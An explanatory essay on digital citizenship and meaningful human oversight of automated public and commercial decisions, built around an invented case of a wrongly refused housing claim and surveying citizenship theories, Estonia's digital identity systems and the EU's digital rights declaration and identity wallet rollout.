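# Digital citizenship and meaningful human oversight of automated decisions

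## Citizens, automated decisions and the people who check them

Digital citizenship is the rights, duties and standing that people have as members of a political community when its dealings run through digital systems. Many of those dealings are decisions about individuals. Public bodies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, banks use it to help assess loan applications, and employers use it to help assess job applicants. The usual safeguard against the software's mistakes is human oversight, in which an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and check its results, and those people can intervene to reduce harm. How much harm they prevent depends largely on practical matters such as what they can see, how long they have and what they have the power to change.

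### A housing claim

In an invented case, a woman who cleans offices for two firms applies to her city's benefits agency for help with her rent. The agency's software compares her application with payroll records and past claims, and gives it a risk score of 87 out of 100. The agency treats anything above 70 as a probable overclaim. The score is wrong because one of her employers bought the other in March, both firms reported the same month's wages, and the software counted them twice. An official opens the file and sees the score in red at the top of the screen. Her payslips, which would reveal the mistake, are four clicks away, but he has forty more files to finish that day and presses "confirm". The refusal goes out under his name the next morning, nine days before her rent is due.

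The software used her application for profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, defines the term. Thomas Helbing, in *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, points out that the definition is broad enough to cover both analysing a person's present situation and predicting how they will behave. The agency did both when it worked out her present income and predicted that she would turn out to have claimed too much.

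The agency would describe its software as decision support, meaning that the software scores or recommends while a person formally decides. In automated decision-making, the software reaches the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the term loosely to cover both AI systems and systems that follow fixed rules and contain no AI. Data protection law uses it more strictly. Under *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a decision counts as automated if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no human had a meaningful part in it.

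Refusing someone help with the rent surely has a significant effect on her, so how her case is classified depends on what the official did before he issued the refusal. If he weighed her circumstances, he was using the score as decision support, but if he merely passed it along, the law may treat the refusal as automated even though he signed it.

Organisations tend to overstate the human role in their decisions. When the ICO examined recruitment software, many employers presented their tools as decision support. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a law firm's account of the findings, the regulator's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful involvement and that the tools were in practice making the decisions. The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in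 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement does not by itself show that oversight was weak, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. The worrying cases are those in which the tool was wrong and the officer agreed anyway.

The official in the housing case is the reviewer, the person who checks a system's output in an individual case. Automation bias is a likely explanation of his click. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and overlook evidence against it, such as payslips four clicks away. The EDPS argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some writers call quasi-automation. It advises organisations whose staff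 rely heavily on recommendations to presume automation and design the oversight as if the system ran alone, though it does not class all decision support as automated decision-making. Workload is another possible explanation of the click. An official with forty files left may confirm a score he distrusts, and training him to be more sceptical of machines would do little to prevent that.

### When a check can happen

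The agency thought its officials were reviewing decisions before they took effect. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential at this stage, because a person can still step in before the output does harm. If the official had opened the payslips, he could have removed the duplicate month, and the woman would have received her money without learning of the error. Better software might have prompted him to check. In a very similar example, the EDPS says that a welfare system that finds income records in conflict with the declared income should alert a person and, where necessary, hand the case over. It also warns against assuming that systems will do this, since many have no mechanism for it.

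Under the GDPR, human intervention is review by a person, which someone can demand after an automated decision about them. It comes late and puts the work on the claimant. She has to find out that software played a part, which people do not always know. Then she has to guess what went wrong and ask somebody to look again, while her rent falls due. But she can also give her own account, which the official never had, including what she knows about the takeover in March.

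The agency can also have staff monitor the system as a whole by studying samples or totals instead of deciding single cases. Where caseloads are large, a person often cannot check every decision as it happens. The EDPS accepts sampling as a practical answer, but warns that reviewers see decisions only after they have taken effect and that errors in cases outside the sample may go unnoticed. A sample would still be valuable to the housing agency. An auditor who pulled two hundred refusals might find the same duplicated month in a dozen of them, a pattern hard to spot one file at a time, and get the software repaired. The repair would help future applicants, but it would not help the woman unless the agency also reopened old cases.

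Engineers and policymakers usually describe such arrangements by placing a person "in", "on" or "over" the loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data and puts out decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the terms by what would happen without the person. Somebody is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, a position Baum and Laux compare to a gate. Somebody is on the loop if decisions come out by default but that person can prevent, alter or override them, which Baum and Laux compare to a switch. For example, an official is in the loop if refusals pile up unsent while he is on holiday, and on the loop if they go out anyway.

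A small design change can move the official from one position to the other. If the agency sends refusals only after he approves them, it has a gate. If it sends them after a day unless he objects, it has a switch, and his silence counts as consent even when he is too busy to check. Baum and Laux observe that an influential older scale of automation places these designs at neighbouring levels, five and six, as though the veto window only added a little more automation. They see a difference in kind, and the housing case supports them. When the official falls behind, a gate delays the letters, whereas a switch lets unchecked refusals go out with any mistakes they contain.

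Neither position guarantees attention. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory sign-off puts the official in the loop even if his clicking has become routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts their account, concludes that such a gate provides no oversight once people pass it routinely. This seems to conflict with the common ranking, in which more human involvement means more control. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call in-the-loop control the strongest form, though also the slowest, but they add that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high, so the two views are closer than they look. The agency needs the housing official's click to issue a refusal and also relies on him to catch refusals that should not go out, but he can do the first job every time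 without doing the second.

"Over the loop" is the least settled of the terms. Darapaneni and colleagues use it for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance, such as the manager who chose 70 as the threshold for a probable overclaim. They consider it a weakness that these people learn late of harm to individuals. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, treated "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing in its 2020 model framework, while Baum and Laux use "on the loop" for both periodic review and setting limits in advance. It is clearest to use "on the loop" for somebody who can stop a particular refusal and "over the loop" for somebody who sets the rules and watches the totals.

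The PDPC's framework also offers a rough method for choosing among the arrangements, based on how likely and how severe any harm would be. A shop can let software recommend products without human oversight, but decisions about rent need more oversight. The phrase "human in the loop" is used so loosely that it conveys very little on its own. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that using the phrase indiscriminately gives systems an unearned appearance of safety.

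### Rights, duties and somebody to hear the claim

The housing claim is also a matter of citizenship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a citizen, in the legal sense, as a person who is free to act according to the law and has the right to claim its protection. Citizens have become entitled to claim more over time, and the classic account of that growth is British.

The sociologist T. H. Marshall (1950), in *Citizenship and Social Class and other essays*, divided citizenship into three elements. Civil rights, which he linked to the courts, are those that individual freedom requires: personal liberty, freedom of speech and belief, property, contract, and the right to justice. Political rights, linked to parliament and local councils, are rights to take part in the exercise of power, as a voter or as a member of an elected body. Social rights, which include help with the rent,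 range from a minimum of economic security to a full share in the kind of life that the society regards as civilised, and they depend on schools and social services. In Marshall's account of England, civil rights took something like their modern form before 1832, political rights spread through the nineteenth century and became universal in principle in 1918, and social rights gained equal standing with the other two only in the twentieth century.

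Citizenship also carries duties. Marshall defined it as a status whose holders are equal in rights and duties, and the duties he listed included paying taxes and insurance contributions, schooling, military service and work. He found most of the others vague, but a benefits claimant's duties are usually quite exact. She must declare her wages truthfully and report changes, and the agency checks her claim against payroll records in case she does not.

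Marshall considered the right to justice "of a different order" from the other civil rights because people use it to defend and assert all their other rights, on equal terms and by due process of law. Without it, a right may exist only on paper, as several examples in his history of England show. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people were equal before the law in principle, but class prejudice and the cost of going to court often kept them from getting a remedy. Paupers who took relief under the Poor Law had to give up other parts of citizenship in exchange, losing their liberty once they entered the workhouse and, until 1918, their vote.

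Even in the new welfare state of the 1940s, Marshall saw a gap between what the state promised citizens and what they could legally claim, most clearly in housing. The law firmly protected tenants in the homes they already had, but a citizen's individual claim to a home went little further than a roof of some kind. The state's larger promise of a decent family home was an obligation to society as a whole, so people could press for it in parliament or the local council but not in court.

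A right against an authority is of little use if nobody with the power to decide can consider the claim. In the housing case, somebody would have to listen to what the woman says about the March takeover, compare it with the score, and have the power to change the result. If the official only confirms the result, and the clerk who answers the telephone can only read the score back to her, she has a right but no remedy, the position Marshall described. Putting a person in charge does not by itself ensure fair treatment. One of Marshall's barriers was people's prejudice, and software that applies the same rule to everybody could in principle treat her more fairly than a prejudiced official would. She would still need somebody to go to when the software used the wrong wages.

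Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives every "data subject", citizen or foreigner, the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use.

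## Six accounts of what digital citizenship is

Scholars and teachers who write about digital citizenship now use the phrase in at least six ways. They have mostly started with questions such as who can get online or how children should behave there. Asking the same four questions of each account makes them easier to compare: who holds a right, against whom, what duty comes with it, and what remedy follows a breach. Several of the accounts are vague about the remedy, which matters most to someone who urgently needs money.

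### Getting online and behaving well

An early and much-cited account bases digital citizenship on internet use. In *Digital Citizenship* (2008), the American political scientists Mossberger, Tolbert and McNeal define it as "the ability to participate in society online". They count people as digital citizens if they use the internet regularly and effectively, which in practice means every day. They borrow Marshall's idea that citizenship includes a share in the life a society regards as normal, and argue that normal life in the United States had come to include the internet.

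Mossberger and colleagues chose daily use as their measure because looser ones hid a good deal of inequality. In surveys by the Pew Internet and American Life Project in early 2006, 73% of Americans said they went online at least occasionally, but only 48% had done so the day before. Somebody who checks email at a friend's house twice a year counts towards the higher figure, but would probably struggle to search for a job or complete a long form. Reading ability also matters. They cite a finding that the average government website required an eleventh-grade reading level, while about half of Americans read at an eighth-grade level or below.

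Mossberger and colleagues base their case for public spending on three traditions of American citizenship that the political scientist Rogers Smith identified. In the liberal tradition, everyone should have a fair chance to get on. The researchers found that people who used the internet at work earned about $118 a week more than otherwise similar workers, and that the gap was almost as large ($111) among the less educated. In the republican tradition, citizens should inform themselves and take part in public life. People who read political news online or used email and chat rooms for politics were more likely to vote in presidential elections, though not in midterms. The third tradition, "ascriptive hierarchy", is the long practice of excluding people because of race, sex or ethnicity. Mossberger and colleagues saw evidence of it online, since poor African Americans and Latinos used the internet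 less than equally poor whites. They concluded that government owes people universal access and an equal education.

In *Questioning Digital Citizenship*, Lindsey Greer (2008), then a law student at New York University, accepted the correlations but doubted that internet use had caused the gains. People with better language or social skills might both earn more and use computers more, and political websites might mainly reach people who were going to vote anyway. She proposed comparing incomes and turnout in towns that expanded broadband with those in similar towns that did not. Her objection is weaker for voting than for wages, because Mossberger and colleagues had used statistical models intended to separate the effect of online news from the effect of readers' existing traits. But such models depend on assumptions about why people go online, and her comparison of towns would be a more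 direct test. The right to get online need not depend on higher wages, because a person who can claim rent support only through a website needs access whatever it does to her pay.

Schools usually mean something else by digital citizenship. In 2004 the American educator Mike Ribble and two colleagues presented it as appropriate behaviour with technology, and their topics included etiquette, safety, access and rights. In practice, misconduct by users gets much of the attention. EBSCO's reference article *Digital Citizenship* lists piracy, plagiarism, hacking, spam and malware, and explains that these are wrong because they violate other people's rights. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, puts more emphasis on democracy. In its 2019 handbook for teachers, Janice Richardson and Elizabeth Milovidov set out the values, skills and knowledge that children need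 online, including active participation and privacy as well as empathy and good manners.

### Claiming rights and sharing control

In *Being Digital Citizens*, Engin Isin and Evelyn Ruppert (2020) argue that people become digital citizens by claiming rights, not by logging on or behaving well. They start from the philosophical idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. A digital act works the same way. When people do something through the internet, such as publishing evidence of an abuse, they may in effect be declaring that "I, we, they have a right to" something. Isin and Ruppert call it inscription when people put the claim into words, as in a bill or manifesto, and enactment when they simply act as though they had the right. Either way, people can act as citizens before any state has recognised their claim.

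Two of Isin and Ruppert's examples involve people who collected their own data. In Argentina, the Ni Una Menos ("Not One Woman Less") movement compiled a register of male violence against women and used it to make claims against femicide. In Britain, people working with the Citizen Sense project measured air quality and used the results to contest harmful conditions where they lived. Isin and Ruppert argue that such work turns people who might passively accept official figures into people who can question them. They also warn that anyone who acts through the internet leaves traces, which states and companies can use to identify and track the people challenging them.

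Technological citizenship is an older idea with a wider scope. Philip Frankenfeld proposed it in 1992 in a paper on technological risk. He argued that people affected by a technology, whether or not they use it, should have rights to information, participation and informed consent, and to a limit on the total danger they bear. He also wanted institutions through which they could exercise these rights and the accompanying duties.

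From about 2016 Dutch writers, including Rinie van Est and Peter-Paul Verbeek, revived the term for a society full of digital technology. Recent versions distinguish between private, social and public life. Each area involves both empowerment, which means taking the opportunities that technology offers, and resilience, which means dealing with its risks. In private life, a person might leave a social network over privacy. In social life, Dutch broadcasters, libraries and museums jointly support alternatives to commercial platforms. In public life, Dutch students organised a referendum against a 2017 law that let the intelligence services intercept internet traffic in bulk. More voters opposed the law than supported it, but the government kept it with amendments and a promise to evaluate it after two years.

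Technological citizenship covers both deleting an app and forcing a government to amend a statute. This breadth makes the concept useful for describing what people do, but less useful for working out what anybody owes them.

### Being watched and ranked

The accounts so far concentrate on what citizens do. Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen (2017), in *Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society*, argue that this is incomplete, because governments and companies also collect data on citizens and sort them into categories. They describe the digital citizen as both "an active citizen and a supervised citizen". The categories can affect which services people receive and how easily they cross borders, yet people often do not know about them and have little redress. The paper followed Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents that revealed the scale of surveillance by American and British agencies.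 Snowden was a former contractor for the US National Security Agency.

Hintz and colleagues want people to have self-determination, which they say requires secure infrastructure, supportive law, adequate public knowledge, and informed use of the technology. British evidence suggested that public knowledge was inadequate. Between 2014 and 2016, their project combined focus groups and interviews with studies of policy and press coverage. Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable, who studied public attitudes for the project, found unease about data collection, confusion about how it worked, and resignation. They called the result "surveillance realism", a state in which people find it hard to imagine society organised any other way. Research in one country just after the leaks cannot establish how common or lasting this mood is. But the mood is a problem for Isin and Ruppert's account, because people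 who consider surveillance inevitable have little reason to claim a right against it.

John Cheney-Lippold found a case in which surveillance affected legal status itself. In *Jus Algoritmi* (2016), Cheney-Lippold examined how the NSA decided whose communications it could monitor. The US Constitution protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but an email address comes without a passport. The agency therefore inferred foreignness from clues such as the language people used, whom they contacted and whose address books they appeared in. According to the leaked documents, analysts chose search terms that would give at least 51% confidence that a target was foreign. A target who reached that level lost the constitutional protection. (The figure is a degree of confidence. Hintz and colleagues, who retell the case, describe it as the share of results pointing to foreignness, which would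 be a different test.)

Cheney-Lippold named this status after the two traditional routes to citizenship, *jus soli* (by place of birth) and *jus sanguinis* (by descent). Unlike citizenship acquired by either route, it could change whenever a person's data changed. Contact with a foreigner counted as a sign of foreignness, and the agency needed only 51% confidence that the other person was foreign too, so doubtful judgments could build on one another. People never learned their status and could not contest it. An analyst who discovered that a target was a citizen had, according to the training material, "nothing to worry about". Cheney-Lippold concludes that algorithmic citizenship "is not really about rights". It is arguably not quite citizenship either, because a misclassified American lost one important protection but kept her passport and her vote.

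The sociologist Marion Fourcade finds something similar in everyday life. *Ordinal citizenship* (Fourcade, 2021) argues that as societies include more people in services such as credit and the internet, they increasingly rank the people they include. In the United States, racial minorities and women fought hard for access to credit. Most people now have it, but a bad credit record can make it harder to rent a flat, get a job or buy insurance. Australia gave demerit points to welfare recipients who missed required activities, and enough points could put their payments at risk. People included in this way have a duty to supply data and behave as the system rewards. Fourcade thinks this duty falls hardest on people who depend on public services, because they face the most intrusive checks.

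She also explains that scoring appealed to people because it seemed to judge them by what they did instead of by their race or sex. Credit scores spread in the United States partly because of laws against discrimination. But behaviour often reflects social position, so scores can reproduce old inequalities while making them look deserved. Scores may also measure something other than merit. Credit card companies, for example, favour customers with long and varied borrowing histories over prudent spenders. A person's rank can also change because the operator altered the rules, even if the person's behaviour stayed the same.

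In *From Liberal to Neoliberal Citizenship*, a commentary on Fourcade, Joppke (2021) sees ranking as part of a larger change in which benefits and even naturalisation come to depend on individual merit and performance. If he is right, better scoring software would solve only a small part of the problem, because even with perfectly accurate scores, people could still have to earn what Marshall thought their status as citizens should guarantee.

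### The housing claim under each account

The six accounts give very different answers to the four questions.

| Account | Who holds the right | Against whom | Duty | Remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and effective use | Every member of society | Government, as the provider of schools and access | Keep informed and take part in politics | Public spending on access and education |
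| Responsible conduct | Users, especially pupils | Mainly other users | Use technology honestly, safely and considerately | Correction or punishment of the user at fault |
| Claims through digital acts | Anyone who makes a claim, alone or with others | States and companies | Act with others | Public pressure, and new legal rights if it succeeds |
| Agency under surveillance | People whose data others collect | States and companies that hold the data | Understand the technology and use it knowingly | Little at present; better law and infrastructure would supply more |
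| Status by algorithm or score | People whom the system classes or ranks favourably | Whoever runs the system, though often not enforceably | Supply data and behave as the system rewards | None in the NSA case; elsewhere, scores are hard to contest |
| Technological citizenship | Everyone whom the technology affects | Government and those who introduce the technology | Become informed and take part | Protest, litigation, votes and referendums |

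Mossberger and colleagues would already count the cleaner in the housing case as a digital citizen if she goes online every day and can manage the agency's form. Better broadband would not have removed the duplicated month from her wages, though it might help her find out how to object. The conduct account is even less useful to her. She did her duty by declaring her wages honestly, but the agency still refused her because its software had mishandled her employers' reports.

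Isin and Ruppert's account would begin to help her if she posted the refusal letter in a tenants' group and found eleven other cleaners with the same problem. Together they could demand correct records, and if they succeeded, the agency might also correct the files of people outside the group. They would be unlikely to achieve this in nine days. The Dutch approach also favours public action, but it would have been most useful before the agency introduced the software.

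Hintz and colleagues would ask whether she knew that the agency was comparing her application with payroll data. If she had known, she might have checked the March entry herself. They also want the law to protect her, which brings their account closest to an enforceable remedy. However, they describe supportive law as a condition for digital citizenship and don't give her a procedure she can use.

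Fourcade's account best describes the woman's position. The agency set the terms of her social right by placing her at 87 on a scale with a cut-off of 70, and her score rose because one company bought another. She is better off than the Americans whom the NSA misclassified, because she received a letter and knows there is something to contest. But to get the money, she needs an official who must reconsider her case quickly and can change the result, and none of the six accounts guarantees her one.

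### Who carries the burden

Critics often complain that the conduct account makes users responsible for problems that institutions create. Every item on EBSCO's list of misconduct is something an individual does to somebody else. A pupil could learn the whole list and still not know that a benefits agency can do wrong by using bad data, or what she could do about it. Isin and Ruppert similarly argue that the debate in general too often treats the internet's problems as matters of individual responsibility. They also think the GDPR relies too heavily on people to manage their own privacy.

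Educators can reasonably reply that much of this material is for children, who need to learn not to steal passwords or bully classmates well before they need to challenge a welfare decision. Those rules also protect other people. The teaching has changed, too. Krueger (2020), in *Digital citizenship is the new citizenship*, reports that when the International Society for Technology in Education revised its standards for students, teachers' comments led to a new definition with more emphasis on using technology to improve the world. The Council of Europe's interest in participation reflects a similar emphasis. A school could quite easily add a lesson on how to question an automated decision.

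Such a lesson would help pupils more than it would restrain agencies. The conduct account could be extended to the official, who also uses technology, and responsible use would surely include opening the payslips before refusing somebody's rent. But he had forty files left that day, and blaming him under a code of conduct without changing his workload would repeat the original mistake, this time with the official. The complaint is therefore fair if anyone offers the conduct account as a complete theory of citizenship, but it is much less damaging to a school course that makes no such claim.

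The claims account has nearly the opposite weakness. It places heavy demands on institutions, but it seems to offer most to people who can make them. Mossberger and colleagues found that poorer and less educated people were less likely to have the access and skills they needed online. Others may be unable to make demands because they are ill, afraid of the agency they depend on, or unaware that software played any part in their case. Americans whom the NSA secretly classed as foreign could hardly claim a right against a classification they had never heard of. Because digital acts leave traces, speaking up may also be riskiest for the people the authorities already watch most closely.

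Isin and Ruppert can point to the word "they" in their formula, which allows a claim to come from someone other than the person who suffered the wrong. Ni Una Menos, for example, makes claims on behalf of women, including those who have died and cannot speak for themselves. Isin and Ruppert also insist that a citizen is a collective figure who acts with others, so they do not expect each person to fight alone. And when a campaign wins a legal right, people who took no part in it can benefit.

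This reply works well for wrongs that many people share and somebody notices, but less well for an isolated error in one file. If the cleaner had been the only person whose employers merged that month, she would have had no group to join and no pattern to publish. A duty on the agency to check refusals before sending them would protect her even if she never complained. People may win such duties by making claims, so the two approaches are compatible, but an agency that waits for complaints will mostly correct errors that affect people who are good at complaining.

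### Citizens, foreigners and customers

Software also scores people who are not citizens. Suppose the cleaner is Brazilian and lives legally in an EU city. The duplicated month would harm her just as much, and the GDPR would give her the same protection as her neighbours. If digital citizenship meant only the rights of nationals, it would exclude her for no good reason.

In some areas of law, nationality decides who gets protection. *Fourth Amendment Rights for Nonresident Aliens* (2019) notes that the NSA has almost unlimited authority to spy on foreigners outside the United States, although doing the same to Americans without individual suspicion would be unconstitutional. Cheney-Lippold was troubled that the agency could treat Americans as foreigners based on their data, but a better test of nationality would not have protected actual foreigners. Scoring can also affect who is allowed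 to stay in a country. Fourcade reports that in February 2020 the US Department of Homeland Security began applying a rule under which credit records could count in decisions on green cards, which give permanent residence.

Customers are also an awkward fit for digital citizenship, because a bank that refuses a loan is not a political community and its customers cannot vote out the board. Chorev's *The digitalizing process*, a review of Fourcade and Kieran Healy's later book *The Ordinal Society*, counts credit card and car insurance companies, along with Google and Amazon, among the makers of the society the book describes. Fourcade observes that companies now control many of the areas in which people claim new rights, and that the citizen is turning into a customer or user. Hintz and colleagues worry that people in these areas depend partly on the benevolence of companies.

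Human rights seem to solve the first problem, because people have them regardless of nationality. They help customers less, since human rights treaties mainly bind states, and a person with a complaint against a lender usually needs a more specific law. People have also long doubted how much human rights are worth to somebody whom no state will protect. Hannah Arendt, who had herself been stateless, wrote of a "right to have rights", meaning a right to belong to a political community that judges people by their actions and opinions. Cheney-Lippold uses her phrase to show what the NSA's targets lacked, since nobody judged them openly or let them answer.

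Isin and Ruppert considered the objection and kept the word "citizen". Their digital citizen does not need a passport from any particular state, because digital acts and the rights people claim through them cross borders. They value the word because it implies acting with others, and because its history includes both exclusion and struggles against it. They also think the word helps distinguish claims against injustice from racist or sexist claims that would impose injustice.

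The last argument is the least convincing, because human rights start from everyone's equality and can draw the same distinction. The argument about acting together is more convincing, because a list of human rights sets out what others must not do to the Brazilian cleaner but gives her only a limited part in deciding how the agency should work. Even so, she may be unable to vote for the people who write the benefit rules, and calling her a digital citizen when she joins a campaign could obscure that disadvantage.

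"Person" therefore seems the best word for protections in individual decisions, as in effect it is in data protection law, so that a foreigner or a bank's customer can demand a review without proving membership of anything. "Citizen" is still useful for the question of who has a say in the rules, including whether a score of 70 should be enough to refuse somebody's rent. Long-term residents without a vote also have a strong case for a say in those rules.

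## Digital identity, digital rights charters and the duty to deal with the state online

Governments have put digital citizenship into practice mainly through charters of digital rights and through identity systems, which let people prove their identity online. Identity systems also make new duties possible, because once most people can identify themselves online, an authority can require everyone to do so.

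### Estonia's cards, databases and logs

Estonia began issuing electronic identity cards in 2002 and made them compulsory for citizens aged 15 and over. The card's chip holds two secret cryptographic keys, each with its own PIN. To log in to a public website, the holder enters the first PIN, and the chip uses the first key to answer a challenge from the site. The site checks the answer against a certificate that links the key to the holder's name and national identity number. The second key produces a digital signature with the same legal force as a handwritten one. The keys never leave the chip, so a thief needs both the card and the PIN.

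The card establishes a person's identity, but a benefits office also needs to know her income. Estonian authorities get such information through X-Road, a data exchange layer that connects separate databases, so no single database has to hold everything. The office's server sends a signed and encrypted request to the tax authority's server, which checks that the office has permission and returns the answer. Both servers log the exchange.

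The software company Nortal analysed X-Road's public operating logs from December 2025 to May 2026 and found more than a thousand active organisations. Of these, 723 were companies, but the 261 government bodies accounted for 75% of the traffic. The system spares people from supplying the same documents to several offices, but it can also spread mistakes quickly. In the housing case, X-Road would have delivered both employers' reports for March to the agency within moments.

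Estonians can see some of this traffic. According to e-Estonia, the state's promotional site, since 2017 anyone with an electronic identity has been able to log in to the state portal and use the Data Tracker to review queries about their data. NIIS, the Estonian-Finnish institute that develops X-Road, noted in 2018 that before the tracker, people could in theory get this information, but had to request it. The tracker covers only the databases connected to it, and according to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each database's owner must build that connection.

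Accounts of what the list contains differ. Federico Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* tells readers that they can see who looked at their data, when and for what purpose. *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a proposed thesis topic from the University of Tartu, suggests that people cannot see which fields somebody read, whether the reader was an employee or a system, or the reason for the query. It adds that a search for a patient's digital prescriptions leaves no entry if there are none. Perhaps both are partly right, and the tracker names an organisation but not the employee. They disagree about whether it shows the purpose, though the Tartu page presents these gaps as a starting point for research, not as findings.

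Even a perfect log would give the cleaner only part of the answer to her question. It could deter a nosy official from reading her file, and it would reduce the secrecy that worried Hintz and colleagues. It would show her that the benefits agency had fetched her wage records on a particular morning, but not that its software had then counted one month twice.

### Services without membership

Since 2014 Estonia has also offered a digital identity to foreigners who live elsewhere. An e-resident can sign documents and run an Estonian company from abroad. The status is not citizenship, gives no right to enter or live in Estonia, and does not exempt holders from taxes at home. By September 2026 the e-Residency programme counted more than 144,000 e-residents, who had set up over 44,000 companies.

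In Marshall's terms, e-residents get some civil rights, chiefly contract and property, but no political rights and no share in the welfare state. Estonia does not claim to offer more, and the programme's director, Liina Vahtras, describes its focus as more companies, more economic activity and more tax revenue. The programme seems to be meeting those aims. ERR News' *Estonian e-residency program brought in €125 million in 2025* reports a good return for a country of about 1.4 million people.

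An e-resident is therefore closer to a customer than to a citizen. That is reasonable for a consultant in Madrid who wants to set up a company and is already a citizen elsewhere. E-residency would do little for the Brazilian cleaner, who already lives under her EU city's rules. A better digital identity would make it easier for her to apply for help, but it would not give her a vote on those rules.

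### What the European Declaration promises

The EU has tried to state in general terms what people should be able to expect. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly proclaimed the *European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles* on 15 December 2022. Its 24 points cover connectivity, education, working conditions, public services, algorithms, privacy and the repair of devices. Several are directly relevant to the housing case. Under the declaration, everyone should have online access to key public services, and nobody should have to supply data more often than necessary. The three institutions also commit themselves to "human supervision of all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights" when algorithms are involved.

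It covers the Brazilian cleaner because the Council widened the draft's scope from EU citizens to "all people living in the EU" (Celeste, 2025, *Digital Constitutionalism, EU Digital Sovereignty Ambitions*).

But she could not win a case with it. A judge can order the agency to pay or reconsider only under a legal rule that binds the agency, and the preamble states that the Declaration "does not affect the content of legal rules or their application". The wording of the individual points confirms this. Celeste sorts them into rights, principles and political commitments, and finds only five phrased as rights: education, working conditions, free expression and assembly, privacy, and confidential communications. Four restate what the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already guarantees, and the fifth, on confidentiality, develops it by adding protection against unlawful online surveillance.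 Online public services appear only as something everyone "should" have, and human supervision only as something the signatories "commit to". Any enforceable right the cleaner has to either must come from other legislation, such as the GDPR.

The Declaration relies on reporting rather than courts. The European Commission reports each year on how far the principles are being applied. Its June 2026 recommendations to member states took the Declaration into account, and governments were due to respond in updated national plans by December. A government that neglects the principles can expect criticism in a report, which puts some pressure on it but gives no financial help to the people affected.

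The Declaration is still worth taking seriously. The Charter of Fundamental Rights was also only a solemn proclamation in 2000, and became binding in 2009 when the Lisbon Treaty gave it legal force. Isin and Ruppert would see the Declaration as a claim made before the law supports it. But it may never become binding, and until it does, a list of unenforceable rights may lead people to think they have more protection than they do.

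### The identity wallet in December 2026

The Declaration's signatories promised everyone the chance to use a "voluntary" digital identity, and on this point binding law did follow. Under Regulation 2024/1183, each member state must provide at least one European Digital Identity Wallet by 24 December 2026, and some private companies must accept wallets a year later. The wallet is a phone app that stores and presents official documents such as an identity card, a driving licence or a disability certificate. It can release one fact at a time. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that somebody could prove she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth.

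Three weeks before the deadline for launching EU digital identity wallets, most governments were going to miss it. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) had counted three countries that had already delivered a wallet. The difference may depend on what counts as a wallet. Italy, France and Finland were furthest along, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*, and were adapting existing apps. But when the same outlet published *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* in November, the Commission's list of certified wallets did not yet include any national wallet. An industry specialist it quoted thought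 meeting every formal requirement could take until late 2027.

Other countries are further behind. Germany is aiming for 2 January, perhaps with very limited functions, and Sweden for 2028 at the earliest. Latvia plans a first version in the first half of 2027 and a fully certified one around the end of that year, according to bb.lv's Russian-language report *Цифровые документы в телефоне откладываются* (2026).

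Ozols blames the Commission's unfinished certification requirements. In the spring, Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* had already quoted the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying it did not expect any security standard for the wallets to be available by the end of the year. It also reported that only 44% of tests against the EU's reference software succeeded at a large test event in late 2025. Delaying the wallets is probably better than releasing insecure ones, because a wallet may give access to so much of a person's life.

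The regulation makes the wallet voluntary, forbids putting people at a disadvantage for not using it, and keeps other existing means of identification available. These rules protect people who refuse the wallet, but they don't guarantee anyone the right to deal with a person at a counter. A city could comply by letting people log in with a bank's app instead, which doesn't help somebody without a smartphone.

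### When online is the only way

Some governments openly require people to deal with them online. Since 2014 Denmark has required residents aged 15 and over to receive official letters in a digital mailbox unless they obtain an exemption. Other governments impose the duty without announcing it, when an office stops printing a form or closes its counter.

The consequences for people who cannot deal with the state online depend on what they were trying to do. If someone fails to file a tax return, the tax office will notice and write to her, possibly with a fine. If she cannot identify herself, because she has lost her phone or her name does not match between two registers, she may lose access to many services on the same day. If she fails to claim a benefit, nobody follows up, and the agency spends less money. She has no refusal to appeal against, and officials have no file to review, because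 the agency has no record of an application. Human oversight of decisions, however good, cannot correct this, since it begins only when there is a decision.

The number of people at risk is large but hard to measure. The European Commission (2026) put the share of Europeans with at least basic digital skills at just over 60%. According to EPR's *2026 State of the Digital Decade Report Shows Progress*, the forecast for 2030 is about 68%, against a target of 80%. These figures do not measure how many people are unable to claim a benefit online, because some people without basic skills will manage a simple form and some with good skills will fail to complete a bad one. Many others get a relative to claim for them, which often means handing over their PIN and letting the relative read everything.

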